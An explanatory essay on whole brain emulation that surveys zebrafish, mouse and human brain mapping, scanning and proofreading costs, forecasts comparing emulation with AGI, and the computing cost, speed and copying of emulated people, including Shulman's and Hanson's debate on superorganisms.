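A five-day-old zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and is transparent, so researchers can see nearly its whole brain under a microscope while it is alive. That makes it well suited to an experiment that emulation badly needs, in which researchers record a brain's activity, then map the same brain to check whether the wiring explains the activity.

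A team from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google has been working since 2019 to record and map the brain of a larval zebrafish, at a cost that Schons puts above $10 million. They held the larva's head still in gel, left its tail free to move and showed it moving patterns, flashes and other stimuli for two hours while recording the activity of more than 70,000 neurons about once a second. Then they scanned the brain with an electron microscope. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain reported that a preliminary version of the combined data was available and that a fully proofread map of a zebrafish brain was forthcoming.

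Existing fish models each cover part of the problem. A Google team trained a network on most of the two-hour recording of brain activity to predict the remaining footage. It did best when predicting a short way ahead, and training it first on data from two other fish didn't help. The model doesn't include the connections between neurons or the fish's body.

Another model used the wiring of about 3,000 brainstem neurons that help hold the eyes steady. The wiring came from one fish, but the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. This suggests that one animal's wiring can explain activity in other animals, at least in a simple circuit that varies little between individuals.

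A third, simZFish, holds its position in flowing water by tracking how its surroundings move across its view, both in simulation and as a swimming robot. Each unit in its network represents a population of neurons, so it models a reflex rather than copying a brain. Nobody has yet combined a fish's complete wiring, its recorded activity and a body in one model.

### The mouse and the human

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and most of them lie too deep for their activity to be recorded with any microscope. Light scatters in brain tissue, so cell-by-cell imaging works only down to about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The widest recordings measure about a million neurons near the surface twice a second. Measuring every neuron in the brain 200 times a second would produce 14 billion measurements a second, about 7,000 times as many as those recordings produce.

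The best data set combining neural activity and wiring comes from the MICrONS consortium. The consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex for nearly 20 hours in total, then mapped a cubic millimetre of tissue from the same region. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, in about 0.2 per cent of the brain. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected about 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals.

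The Allen Institute built a detailed model of 52,000 neurons from the mouse's visual cortex, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. The model reproduced average firing rates and the neurons' stronger responses to lines at certain angles. Researchers later found that the model's pattern of currents across the cortex was wrong, and fixed it by changing the connection strengths and adding feedback from elsewhere in the brain.

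The older Blue Brain Project simulated 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex in great detail. It had no map of the real connections, so its software connected neurons whose branches came close together. The model's activity resembled that of real tissue, but this does not prove the model was accurate, because many different combinations of neuron and synapse settings can produce the same overall activity.

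Artificial networks do better at pure prediction. One team trained a network on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films, and it predicted how individual neurons would respond to new films. The network is a good simulation of part of the visual cortex, but it isn't an emulation because it doesn't include a map of which neurons connect to which.

There are even less data on human brains. Surgeons treating a patient for epilepsy removed a piece of temporal cortex, and researchers imaged about a cubic millimetre of it, or 0.00007 per cent of a brain. Software found 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses. The first release included only 104 proofread neurons, each of which took an expert more than three and a half hours to check. Recordings of neurons in living people come from patients who already need brain surgery. In one study of eight patients, surgeons inserted probes that recorded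 up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

The 2024 Fudan simulation has as many neurons as a human brain, but we can learn little about emulation from its success. Its builders adjusted it until its output resembled brain scans from a person looking at pictures, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. Each point in such a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a good match doesn't show that any single simulated neuron behaves correctly.

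### The cost of scanning a human brain

To trace the finest fibres in a brain, a scan needs voxels (three-dimensional pixels) about 10 nanometres on each side. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10^17 of them. The best electron microscopes sustain up to about 200 million voxels a second, so imaging the whole mouse brain would take one machine 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 80 years, and twenty machines about four years.

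A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so imaging a human brain would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues quote a higher figure of 30,000 electron microscopes running for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years.

Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue before imaging it, may turn out much cheaper. In a 2025 demonstration, researchers swelled mouse cortex about 16-fold in each direction and imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would image about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take nearly 900,000 microscope-years, more than with electron microscopy. But they used a fairly ordinary microscope that captured 17 million voxels a second. A newer design, ExA-SPIM, captures 946 million, about 56 times as many.

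| Method | Microscope-years for a mouse brain | Microscope-years for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 80 | 190,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, as demonstrated in 2025 | 370 | 890,000 |
| Expansion microscopy at ExA-SPIM's speed | 7 | 16,000 |

An ExA-SPIM microscope costs $175,000 to $250,000, so enough of them to scan a human brain in a year would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion. This estimate assumes that ExA-SPIM can keep its speed on tissue swollen 16-fold in each direction, which nobody has yet achieved. It has reached that speed only with much less expansion, at a resolution too coarse for tracing every neuron. Swelling the tissue 16-fold multiplies its volume by about 4,000, so technicians would have to prepare and image nearly five cubic metres of gel without distorting it. If they need several rounds of staining to see enough different proteins, the imaging time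 grows with each round.

Until recently, correcting the software's tracing mistakes looked far more expensive than taking the pictures. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging for a complete mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million, using 20 electron microscopes for about five years, according to Schons. Human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project might have taken 17 years.

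Google's tracing program PATHFINDER has since cut the proofreading needed by a factor of about 80. The program proposes joining two fragments of a neuron, and a network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons scores how plausible the resulting shape is. An 80-fold cut would reduce the Wellcome Trust's proofreading bill to between $90 million and $260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging. Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could be completed in about five years for $100 million, if the newest methods work together at that scale. Even for a fly, though, Januszewski and Jain say that checking and labelling the neurons still takes years of human effort.

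An 80-fold cut in proofreading time would not be nearly enough to map a human brain. At three and a half hours per neuron, proofreading 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours. Dividing that by 80 leaves nearly 4 billion hours, or about two million people working for a year. The true figure would probably be higher, because the neurons in the human sample were cut off at its edges and whole neurons have much longer branches. A human connectome therefore depends on automating proofreading almost completely, which Schons and many experts he consulted expect to happen fairly soon.

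Making neurons easier to tell apart also reduces errors. The non-profit E11 Bio uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own combination of 18 proteins, which stains then reveal. In a small volume of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. But the cells have to make the proteins while they are alive, so using the method on a person would mean giving them gene therapy throughout the brain before they died.

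Schons roughly estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions, assuming proofreading is essentially automated. He multiplied his mouse estimate by 1,000 and assumed current prices for microscopes and storage. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, images of a human brain at 10 nanometres would fill 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, or around a billion one-terabyte drives. Compression has shrunk such images up to 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce the number of drives to around ten million.

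### Why a connectome is not enough

Even a perfect connectome would leave out the receptors and ion channels that electron microscopes mostly miss. The same transmitter can have different effects depending on which receptors the receiving cell has. Expansion microscopy can help because researchers can stain the swollen tissue for particular proteins. One team has shown more than 20 kinds of protein in the same piece of mouse brain. Nobody knows how many kinds an emulation would need, and Schons worries that it could be hundreds.

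Neurons also send signals outside the wiring by releasing small molecules called neuropeptides. These can drift to cells that share no synapse with the neuron and change how those cells respond for seconds or hours. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs.

Signalling outside the synapses has a large effect on brain activity. In a 2023 experiment, a team activated the worm's head neurons with light while recording the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently from what the anatomy predicted because of this additional signalling. No simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides, which carry some of the signals outside the synapses. In mice, researchers have sensors for only a few of the brain's hundreds of peptides.

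Stimulating neurons and watching what follows can fill some of these gaps, and a connectome greatly reduces the number of pairs to test. A fly's brain has about 20 billion possible pairs of neurons, too many to test, but only about 0.01 per cent of them share a synapse, which leaves some two million to measure. This shortcut assumes that neurons without a synapse between them hardly affect each other directly, which the worm experiment gives some reason to doubt.

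Plasticity is a harder problem, because a scan captures only one moment. To work out the rule by which a synapse strengthens or weakens, researchers would ideally measure it, let the animal have some experience, and measure it again hours or days later. The methods that can map every synapse in a piece of brain destroy the tissue, so they allow only one measurement. Calcium imaging can follow the same living cells for days, but it shows their activity, not the strength of every synapse.

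Scientists could instead compare the connectomes of trained and untrained animals. That would take many connectomes, which is still too expensive in mice. It would also be hard to tell which differences came from learning if two worms of the same age can differ in nearly half their connections.

Researchers can repeatedly measure neurons grown in a dish, and they have found rules that fit the results. Under one well-known rule, a synapse changes according to which of two neurons fired first and how much time passed before the other fired. It is much less clear whether these rules hold in a living brain, where activity is irregular and the chemistry shifts. Learning that lasts for days also depends on cells making new proteins, and sleep, stress, hormones and drugs all affect it, but the simple rules include none of these factors.

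A human emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might seem normal at first. It could talk, recognise its friends and remember its childhood, because those abilities rely mainly on connections already in the scan. Over days or weeks, its moods, habits and new memories could drift from what the original person's would have been. Short tests wouldn't catch this, and none of the leading animal models has learned anything over days that researchers could check against a real animal.

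In September 2026, a team led from Columbia University published a connectome of part of the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish, where the animal learns to predict its own sensory signals. The team combined this static map with other information about the circuit to produce a model of how it learns. Januszewski and Jain, whose group took part, call it the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. So a destructive scan can help to explain learning when scientists already know a good deal about the circuit from other experiments, but they know that much about very few circuits in the human brain.

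Researchers could learn the rules from other brains and take only the wiring from the person being copied. This would work if people's synapses differ mainly in arrangement and strength, and change in much the same way. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because their builders will have to pool data from many individuals. He considers copying a particular person, with their memories and personality, a further and more speculative step.

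## The argument that AI will come first

According to the explainer *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, researchers tend to expect that the first AGI won't be an emulation. Most recent forecasts support this view, and so do some basic differences between the two kinds of research. If the researchers are right, the next question is how long emulation would take once AGI could help with it.

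### Forecasts for emulation and for AGI

Schons made the most detailed recent forecast for emulation after a year of research and discussions with more than 50 researchers. He thinks a well-validated emulation of a fly or a fish larva could arrive in three to eight years. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay it until the 2090s.

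The early dates and the budget both look optimistic. In his October 2025 guide, Schons warns that recording a mouse's whole brain may not be possible until late this century, if at all. A mouse emulation in the 2030s would therefore depend on working out what neurons do from their structure and chemistry, an approach he calls speculative. He estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current prices, so a complete emulation for tens of billions depends on prices falling a long way.

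In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, gave almost the same forecast of three to eight years for the fly and the fish, and "likely a few decades" for a human. This adds little independent support, because the institute was reporting on the study that Schons led and an institute investigator co-wrote.

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) gives an older forecast, based on a statistical model. The model picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, such as how much computing an emulation needs, how much money a project would have, and how fast scanning and neuroscience will improve. It then works out the year in which everything needed is available. Repeating this many times gives a spread of years, which is the forecast.

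Hanson quoted the results in a blog post, *Computing cost floor soon*. If emulation ever arrives, the model gives it a 10 per cent chance of arriving before 2040, 25 per cent by 2047, 50 per cent by 2059 and 75 per cent by 2074. Other accounts of the paper give 2064 as the median, perhaps because they describe a different version. The difference is small compared with the range of the forecast.

Hanson mainly objected to Sandberg's assumption that computing costs would soon stop falling, as they nearly do in the model by about 2040. If costs keep falling after that, emulation could arrive sooner in the runs where expensive computing delayed it. Alstott (2014) pointed out in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that emulation needs a large network of technologies, and that most forecasts consider only a fraction of them. A slow technology left out of a forecast can hold up everything else, so such forecasts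 are more likely to be too early than too late.

The table puts these forecasts beside some for AGI.

| Forecast by | Made in | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | 2014 | Human emulation, assuming it ever arrives | 25% by 2047, 50% by 2059, 75% by 2074 |
| Schons | 2026 | First human emulation, not of a particular person | Late 2040s if all goes well, possibly 20 to 50 years later |
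| Allen Institute | May 2026 | Emulation of a human brain | A few decades away |
| Hanson | Early 2020s | Human-level AI | 50% by 2150 |
| Scott Alexander | 2026 | AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 75% by 2045 |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | Full automation of AI research | A little under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* | 2026 | AGI, not precisely defined | Within 20 years, probably 5 to 10 |

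The AGI forecasts are for different achievements. A system that could do all of AI research might still be bad at legal work, so Redwood Research's milestone could come well before Alexander's. Alexander defines AGI by intelligence, so slow adoption by employers would not delay his milestone.

The emulation forecasts also differ in what they count as an emulation. Schons's date is for a generic emulation, not a copy of a particular person. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that Schons's target is weaker still, a model with frozen synapses that would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. But Schons's essay lists changes in wiring among the things any viable emulation must include.

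Even with these differences, the gap is wide. Alexander gives AGI a 75 per cent chance of arriving by 2045, two years before Sandberg's model gives emulation even a 25 per cent chance. Only Hanson's forecast reverses the order, and he made it before most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. People who disagree about the order are mostly disagreeing about AI, because replacing Alexander's AGI forecast with Hanson's changes which technology probably comes first, while replacing one emulation forecast with another makes little difference.

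### Why AI research moves faster

AI has far more money and people than brain emulation. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience, excluding medical research, in ten years, and that Apple alone spent about 25 times as much on research and development over a similar period. Only a small part of the $8 billion went to emulation, which employs fewer than 500 people.

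AI researchers can also test ideas faster. They can change the design of a network, train a small version and see the result within hours or days. A team that changes how it prepares brain tissue has to preserve, swell, stain and image a new sample before it can see the result. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives two months as an optimistic time for one round of building, testing and improving a whole-brain scanning process, or six rounds a year. According to Schons, the team that recorded and scanned a single zebrafish larva needed hundreds of attempts over about five years.

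Each species tends to need its own breakthroughs in brain recording. Schons explains that researchers may lack the genetic tools to make a new species' neurons glow. The animal may not tolerate being held still under a microscope, or its neurons may lie too deep to see. AI developers have had an easier time, because broadly the same training methods have worked on small networks and large ones.

AI itself is likely to widen the gap, because it can speed up software work more than laboratory work. Suppose a fraction p of a project's time goes on steps that AI can't speed up, and AI does everything else s times faster. The whole project then goes

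1 / (p + (1 − p)/s)

times faster. If half the time is physical, even infinitely fast AI would only halve the total. AI research has limits of this kind too, since large training runs take a long time on scarce chips, but much more of it consists of writing and testing software.

Emulation research might even produce brain-inspired AI before it produced an emulation, because an AI developer could use a single discovery about the brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving 5 to 95 per cent of the problems in emulation would help AI development, and that a research programme is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

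This is possible, but neuroscience hasn't contributed much to AI recently. An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* sorts 20 major advances in deep learning by how much they owed to neuroscience. Only two owed it a lot: the idea of a neural network (1958) and the convolutional network (1989), a design for recognising images. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is among the 13 that owed it nothing. A discovery about the brain could matter more if current methods stall, but AI is currently ahead without one.

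### How soon emulation could follow AGI

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives the fullest estimate of the delay after AGI. The news aggregator PulseAugur lists its author as djbinder, who appears to be Damon Binder. Binder has a doctorate in physics and studies biological risks at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to his profile from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers.

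Binder wrote the memo with Claude's help and credits Claude with the appendices, which contain most of the arithmetic. The figures are rough, and at least one claim is wrong. The memo describes a four-year electron microscope scan of a whole mouse brain as if it had happened, but nobody has done one.

The table shows which parts of Binder's three steps AI could speed up.

| Step | Time needed | What AI could speed up | What stays physical |
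|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the functional model | 3 to 12 months | Choosing experiments, simulating molecules | Growing neurons, at 1 to 3 months a batch |
| Emulate a mouse and check it | 2 to 4 months | Tracing neurons, correcting mistakes, building the model | Scanning the brain, observing living mice |
| Scan a person | 2 to 4 months | Tracing neurons, correcting mistakes | Several weeks of chemical preparation, then imaging |

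Binder estimates that the steps would take from about six months to more than a year in total. Individually, they add up to between 7 and 20 months, so his lowest estimate assumes that some of them overlap. In his summary he gives a longer delay of "several years" after AGI, which his step-by-step estimate doesn't support.

The functional model has the widest range because nobody knows how many experiments AI could replace with simulations. Researchers would grow neurons, stimulate them in a controlled way, then preserve them and measure what had changed. In the best case they would need two batches of neurons, one to find the rules and one to check them. If simulations didn't help much, they would need three or four.

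Simulation still needs to improve a great deal. Researchers recently used about 2,400 hours of processor-core time to simulate ten seconds of one set of chemical reactions in a dendritic spine, the tiny bulge on a neuron that receives a synapse. Learning involves many more reactions over minutes or hours. Binder estimates that a simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, though he thinks a superintelligence might find much cheaper ways to simulate.

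Researchers would emulate a mouse before a human because scanning destroys the brain. If a team discovers afterwards that it should have stained another protein, it can't scan the same brain again. Scanning and emulating a mouse would show whether the team was collecting the right information, and a careful team might want to try monkeys as well.

Learning is the hardest part of the emulation to check, since the effects of slightly wrong learning rules might not show at first. To catch such an error, researchers would have to compare emulated mice with living ones for weeks or longer. They could run the emulation faster, but they would still have to wait for the living mice.

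For the human scan, robots or technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each. Each block would take four to five days to set in gel, swell, stain and image. More equipment would let them process more blocks at once, but it wouldn't speed up the chemistry. Tracing the neurons would take an advanced AI very little effort.

### What could make the wait longer

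Binder measures the time to emulation from the arrival of AGI but assumes that a superintelligence does the work. An AGI no better than a good human researcher could run in many copies and work around the clock, but it would still guess wrong about which proteins to stain or which simulations to trust. If superintelligence arrived two years after AGI, some of that time would add to the wait for emulation.

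Getting enough microscopes could also be difficult. Imaging a brain in a year would take 16,000 of them, and doing it in three months would take 64,000. The larger number would cost $11 billion to $16 billion, roughly in line with Binder's allowance of around $10 billion for equipment. But manufacturers currently make only a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. Binder assumes that they could build the rest while other researchers worked on the functional model, which would mean producing more than a century's worth, at today's rate, in a year or less. Advanced AI and robots might make this possible, but somebody would have to order the microscopes before knowing whether the functional model worked.

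They wouldn't know how many proteins to stain, either. One pass of imaging can show four to six kinds, so if the emulation needed 100, they would have to image the whole brain 17 to 25 times.

The estimate can also be tested against Schons's optimistic schedule, which puts the first human emulation about 22 years from now. Cutting that to between 7 and 20 months would be a speed-up of 13 to 38 times. By the formula above, the physical steps could take up no more than about 3 to 8 per cent of the original schedule, even if AI did everything else instantly. That is conceivable, because much of the 22 years would be spent raising money, training people and building laboratories one after another. But Schons doubts that AI's gains at individual steps would multiply across the whole process.

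The estimate also leaves out the time needed to get legal permission to scan a person, which could be long if the volunteer is still alive.

### What could make it shorter

Growing neurons may delay research less than Binder assumes. If a laboratory started a new batch every week, it would always have mature neurons ready once the first batch matured. It would have to wait only when an experiment required a new kind of engineered cell.

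A better way to scan brains could save more. Binder doubts that even a superintelligence could find one, though he admits he hasn't tried hard to work it out. He starts from the amount of information in a human brain, which has about 170 trillion synapses. Describing each one takes roughly 100 bits, so the total is 1.7 × 10^16 bits, or about two petabytes. This information is spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue, in features about 15 nanometres across. Much of it comes from the person's own experience, so nobody could fill it in from other brains.

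This is a good argument against scanning a living brain from outside, where no known signal combines enough depth with enough resolution, but it is less convincing as a limit on every possible method. Two petabytes spread over a month is less than a gigabyte a second, which a fast network cable can carry. The difficulty is getting a sensor close enough to every synapse. Imaging a brain at 10 nanometres produces about 10^21 bytes, about 500,000 times more than the description of the synapses requires. A method that measured only what the emulation needed might be much faster.

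Researchers already have one idea along these lines, DNA barcoding, in which a virus gives each neuron its own genetic label and sequencing the labels shows which neurons connect. Mapping a person this way would require the virus to reach all 86 billion neurons while the person was alive, and nobody has yet used the method to map every synapse in a brain. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of an ambitious uploading proposal, also mentions barcoding as a possible obstacle.

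Another option is a form of X-ray imaging that can show details smaller than 40 nanometres without slicing the tissue. So far it has worked only on samples tens of micrometres across, and imaging a human brain at its present speed would take millions of years. Binder doubts that it can be faster than electron microscopes.

Tiny machines that could enter the brain and record from inside would make a bigger difference. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) names such probes as one of the two most uncertain factors in whether emulation arrives by 2063. Binder mentions nanobots only in passing in the memo, but he treats the arrival of advanced nanotechnology after AGI as an open question in *Damon Binder (Strategy and Forecasting)*, MATS's outline of research he supervises. So it seems too early to rule out a faster scan, though even with one, researchers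 would still need time to watch real neurons learn.

The wait also depends on when AGI arrives. Binder estimates that emulation research done before AGI would shorten the wait by only half a month if AGI is three years away, and by three months if it is twenty years away. The three-month estimate looks too low. He broadly accepts Schons's dates, which imply that researchers will probably have emulated a mouse by the mid-2040s. An AGI built then could start with a tested scanning process and a working model of how a mammal's neurons learn, and most of the remaining work would be adapting them to a human brain. An AGI built in 2029 would start with much less, perhaps a good model of a fly.

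## Whether emulated people could amount to superintelligence, and at what cost

The first emulated person would be about as clever as the volunteer who was scanned. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), summarises his three ways to go far beyond that. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and does best on problems they can divide between them. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that are beyond humans in practice, just as many human tasks are beyond other animals.

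Emulated people might achieve any of these forms of superintelligence. A faster computer would speed them up, copying would multiply them, and selecting or editing variants might make them smarter. They could also work on AI and build a superintelligence that wasn't a copy of anybody. Bostrom thought each form could eventually lead to the others, so emulated people might need to achieve only one.

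Running emulated people faster looks like the simplest route to superintelligence. In a passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), Bostrom imagines an emulated person running 10,000 times as fast as a biological brain and writing a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, the person would experience about four and a half years in four hours. At a million times human speed, they would experience about 900 years in an eight-hour working day. Whether emulated people could run at such speeds, or in large numbers, depends on how much computing each one needs.

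### What one emulated person would cost to run

Binder calculates the cost in his memo on emulation and AI, starting from a detailed brain model in the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. The model divides each neuron into five compartments and updates everything 10,000 times a second.

- Each of the 86 billion neurons needs 3.45 million operations a second, which makes about 3 × 10^17 in total.
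- Each of the 170 trillion synapses needs eight operations per update, or 80,000 a second, which makes about 1.4 × 10^19 in total.

Synapses therefore account for 98 per cent of the computation, and the total is still about 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second. An H100 can do 67 trillion general-purpose operations a second, so the model needs about 209,000 of them. H100s also have much faster circuits for multiplying dense tables of numbers, which is most of what a language model does, but a simulation of the brain's sparse wiring can't use them.

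Moving the data would take even more chips than the arithmetic. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, reading all of them 10,000 times a second means moving 27 billion gigabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so this would take nine million chips. The model also leaves out long-term plasticity. Adding it roughly doubles the arithmetic, to 3 × 10^19 operations a second, and doubles the memory to about 5 petabytes (5 million gigabytes).

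Binder's appendix proposes three ways to cut these numbers. The first is to update a synapse only when a signal arrives. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so nearly all of a synapse's 10,000 updates a second are wasted. A program could instead calculate, at each signal, how the synapse had changed since the last one. That takes about 100 operations, so at one signal a second the synapse would need about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

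The neurons themselves still need constant updating, so the saving on the whole brain is much smaller. Binder estimates it at 10 to 50 times and uses about 25. This change also removes most of the data traffic. The second proposal is to store numbers less precisely, which doubles the speed of the chips and cuts the memory to about 3.5 petabytes.

With these two changes, about 9,000 chips could do the arithmetic. The appendix gives about 5,000, apparently because it counts the gain from lower precision twice. The difference doesn't affect the final cost, because memory now determines how many chips are needed. The computer has to hold every synapse in fast memory, whether or not it is active, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes.

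In the body of the memo, Binder says that an emulated person needs 3 to 5 petabytes of memory and 10,000 to 40,000 chips. These ranges don't match, because three petabytes would fill 37,500 chips and five would fill 62,500. The lower chip counts depend on the appendix's third proposal, which is to delete the weakest 50 to 90 percent of the brain's synapses.

| Version of the model, with long-term plasticity | Memory (petabytes) | H100s needed to hold it | Cost per hour at $2 a chip |
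|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision, every synapse | 5 | 62,500 | $125,000 |
| Lower precision, every synapse | 3.5 | 44,000 | $88,000 |
| Lower precision, moderate pruning | 2 | 25,000 | $50,000 |
| Lower precision, heavy pruning | 1 | 12,500 | $25,000 |

Binder rounds the last three rows to 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000 chips. His central estimate is 20,000 chips, which cost $40,000 an hour.

That looks optimistic for a copy of a particular person. Nobody has tested pruning on a detailed brain simulation or knows how much of a person's memory lies in weak synapses. Binder himself estimates that describing a brain's synapses alone takes about two petabytes, so the heavily pruned version would have room for only half of that. Until somebody shows that pruning is harmless, about $90,000 an hour is a safer figure.

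Even at $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior knowledge worker, running one emulated person for a year would cost $350 million. The 40 million H100 equivalents forecast for the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulated people if they did nothing else. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulated person could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model.

These are today's prices, and human emulation is probably decades away. If the cost of running a given model halved every two years, it would fall 200-fold in about 15 years, and an emulated person would then cost no more than the $200-an-hour worker. So by the time emulation arrives, emulated people may be cheap enough to compete with biological workers. Emulated people would still struggle to compete with AI, because cheaper chips would also lower the cost of running AI.

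### How fast an emulated person could run

Hanson says in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that emulated people would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. Binder, who has very different computers in mind, puts the limit at about five times human speed.

Binder's computer is a cluster of 20,000 H100s joined by present-day networks. His model advances in steps of 100 microseconds of brain time, and every chip must finish its share and exchange signals before the next step can begin. At N times human speed, the chips have 100/N microseconds for each step. Each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons, and updating those takes about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for synapses and communication. At ten times, a step lasts ten microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. At 100 times, a step would last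 one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and come back.

Adding chips would cost more and leave each one with fewer neurons to update, but it wouldn't make messages travel faster. Better programming might help by reducing how often distant parts of the model exchange signals. Signals between distant parts of a living brain often take several milliseconds, so those parts of the model may not need to exchange them at every step. Five is therefore probably not a hard limit, even on present chips, but nobody has got close to it. The Fudan simulation used 14,000 graphics chips and far simpler neurons, and still ran at about 1/120 of real time.

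Hanson had in mind a simpler brain model and computers up to a century in the future. His 1994 figure of 10^15 instructions a second is about 14,000 times less than Binder's starting model needs. His memory figure of 10^15 bits, or 0.125 petabytes, is 24 to 40 times less than Binder's 3 to 5 petabytes. He also assumed nanomechanical computers, with working parts not much bigger than molecules, which nobody has built. On those assumptions, a brain small enough for a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall could run on 16 watts at about 260 times the speed of a biological brain.

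A speed-up of 1,000 times doesn't seem physically impossible. Each step of the emulation would last 100 nanoseconds, long enough for a signal in a computer to travel about 20 metres. If all the parts had to exchange signals at every step, the machine would have to fit in a large room. At a million times human speed, the signal would travel only two centimetres per step, so the machine would have to be about that small. Most of Bostrom's examples therefore need hardware that doesn't exist yet. On today's chips, an emulated person might do a week's thinking in a day and a half, which would be useful but wouldn't amount to superintelligence.

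### How much of the computing is necessary

The researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10^15 operations a second would be enough to match the useful work a brain does. Binder cites this figure, but his own estimate for an emulation is 300 to 1,000 times as many, even after his reductions.

If Carlsmith is roughly right, most of the computing in an emulation goes into imitating biology, and about 15 H100s, which together cost $30 an hour, could in principle do the same thinking as a brain. AI developers can look for any program that does this thinking, whereas emulation developers have to copy the brain's method until somebody learns which parts to leave out. Binder thinks a program designed for the purpose could do even better, because evolution had to build brains out of slow cells and much of what a brain does has nothing to do with abstract thought.

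Emulators might close some of the gap through distillation, training a small network to imitate a large one. Binder expects this to work fairly well for predicting a person's behaviour over the next few seconds. He is much less confident that it could capture how a person's beliefs and memories change over years. To produce the training data, researchers might have to run the full emulation through years of subjective life, which could be unethical as well as expensive.

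A distilled network might also lose what made it a copy of a particular person, because it would have just as many memories to preserve even if its arithmetic were cut to 10^15 operations a second.

### Many copies of a few people

An employer with one excellent emulated programmer could make a thousand copies of her without training anybody. The copies would start with the same skills and aims, which might make them easier to organise than a thousand strangers.

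Carl Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that competition would push such copies to cooperate much more closely than people do now. By a superorganism he meant a group of related emulated people who will each accept deletion for the sake of the group's aims. One advantage of such a group is that its members can avoid fatigue. An emulated worker saves her state regularly and notes when she works best. For each short job, the group runs a new copy from the state saved at that time and deletes it when the job is done. If a job needs preparation, she studies first and then saves a new state. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

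Deleting copies only works if they agree to it. Some people believe that they would survive if somebody with their memories and character carried on. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death. A few such people would be enough, because employers could make as many copies of them as needed.

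The group could also keep its members loyal by testing a saved copy thoroughly, running it for a limited time and replacing it before experience changed its values. In a market where wages barely covered the cost of computing, even a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware. Shulman expected them to win wars too. Losing 90 per cent of its members would be a catastrophe for an ordinary population, but a superorganism could restore them from saved copies once it had new computers.

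Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that shared values have greater drawbacks and smaller benefits than Shulman supposed. Firms and teams often share values closely, but nations rarely do, even though wars have rewarded large-scale coordination for thousands of years. Copies who do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge that knowledge into one mind. A group that keeps restarting its members from a single saved version therefore loses much of what they learned. Hanson thought that contracts and property rights could secure most of the benefits of shared values. For example, an emulated person could agree before being copied that the copy would stop running when it could no longer pay for its computer.

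Hanson's argument about the size of these groups is stronger than Shulman's. Shulman shows why a firm might employ a million copies of one accountant, but not that a single group would take over the whole economy. He is convincing on the simpler point that resetting a worker to her best hour would be valuable even in an ordinary firm.

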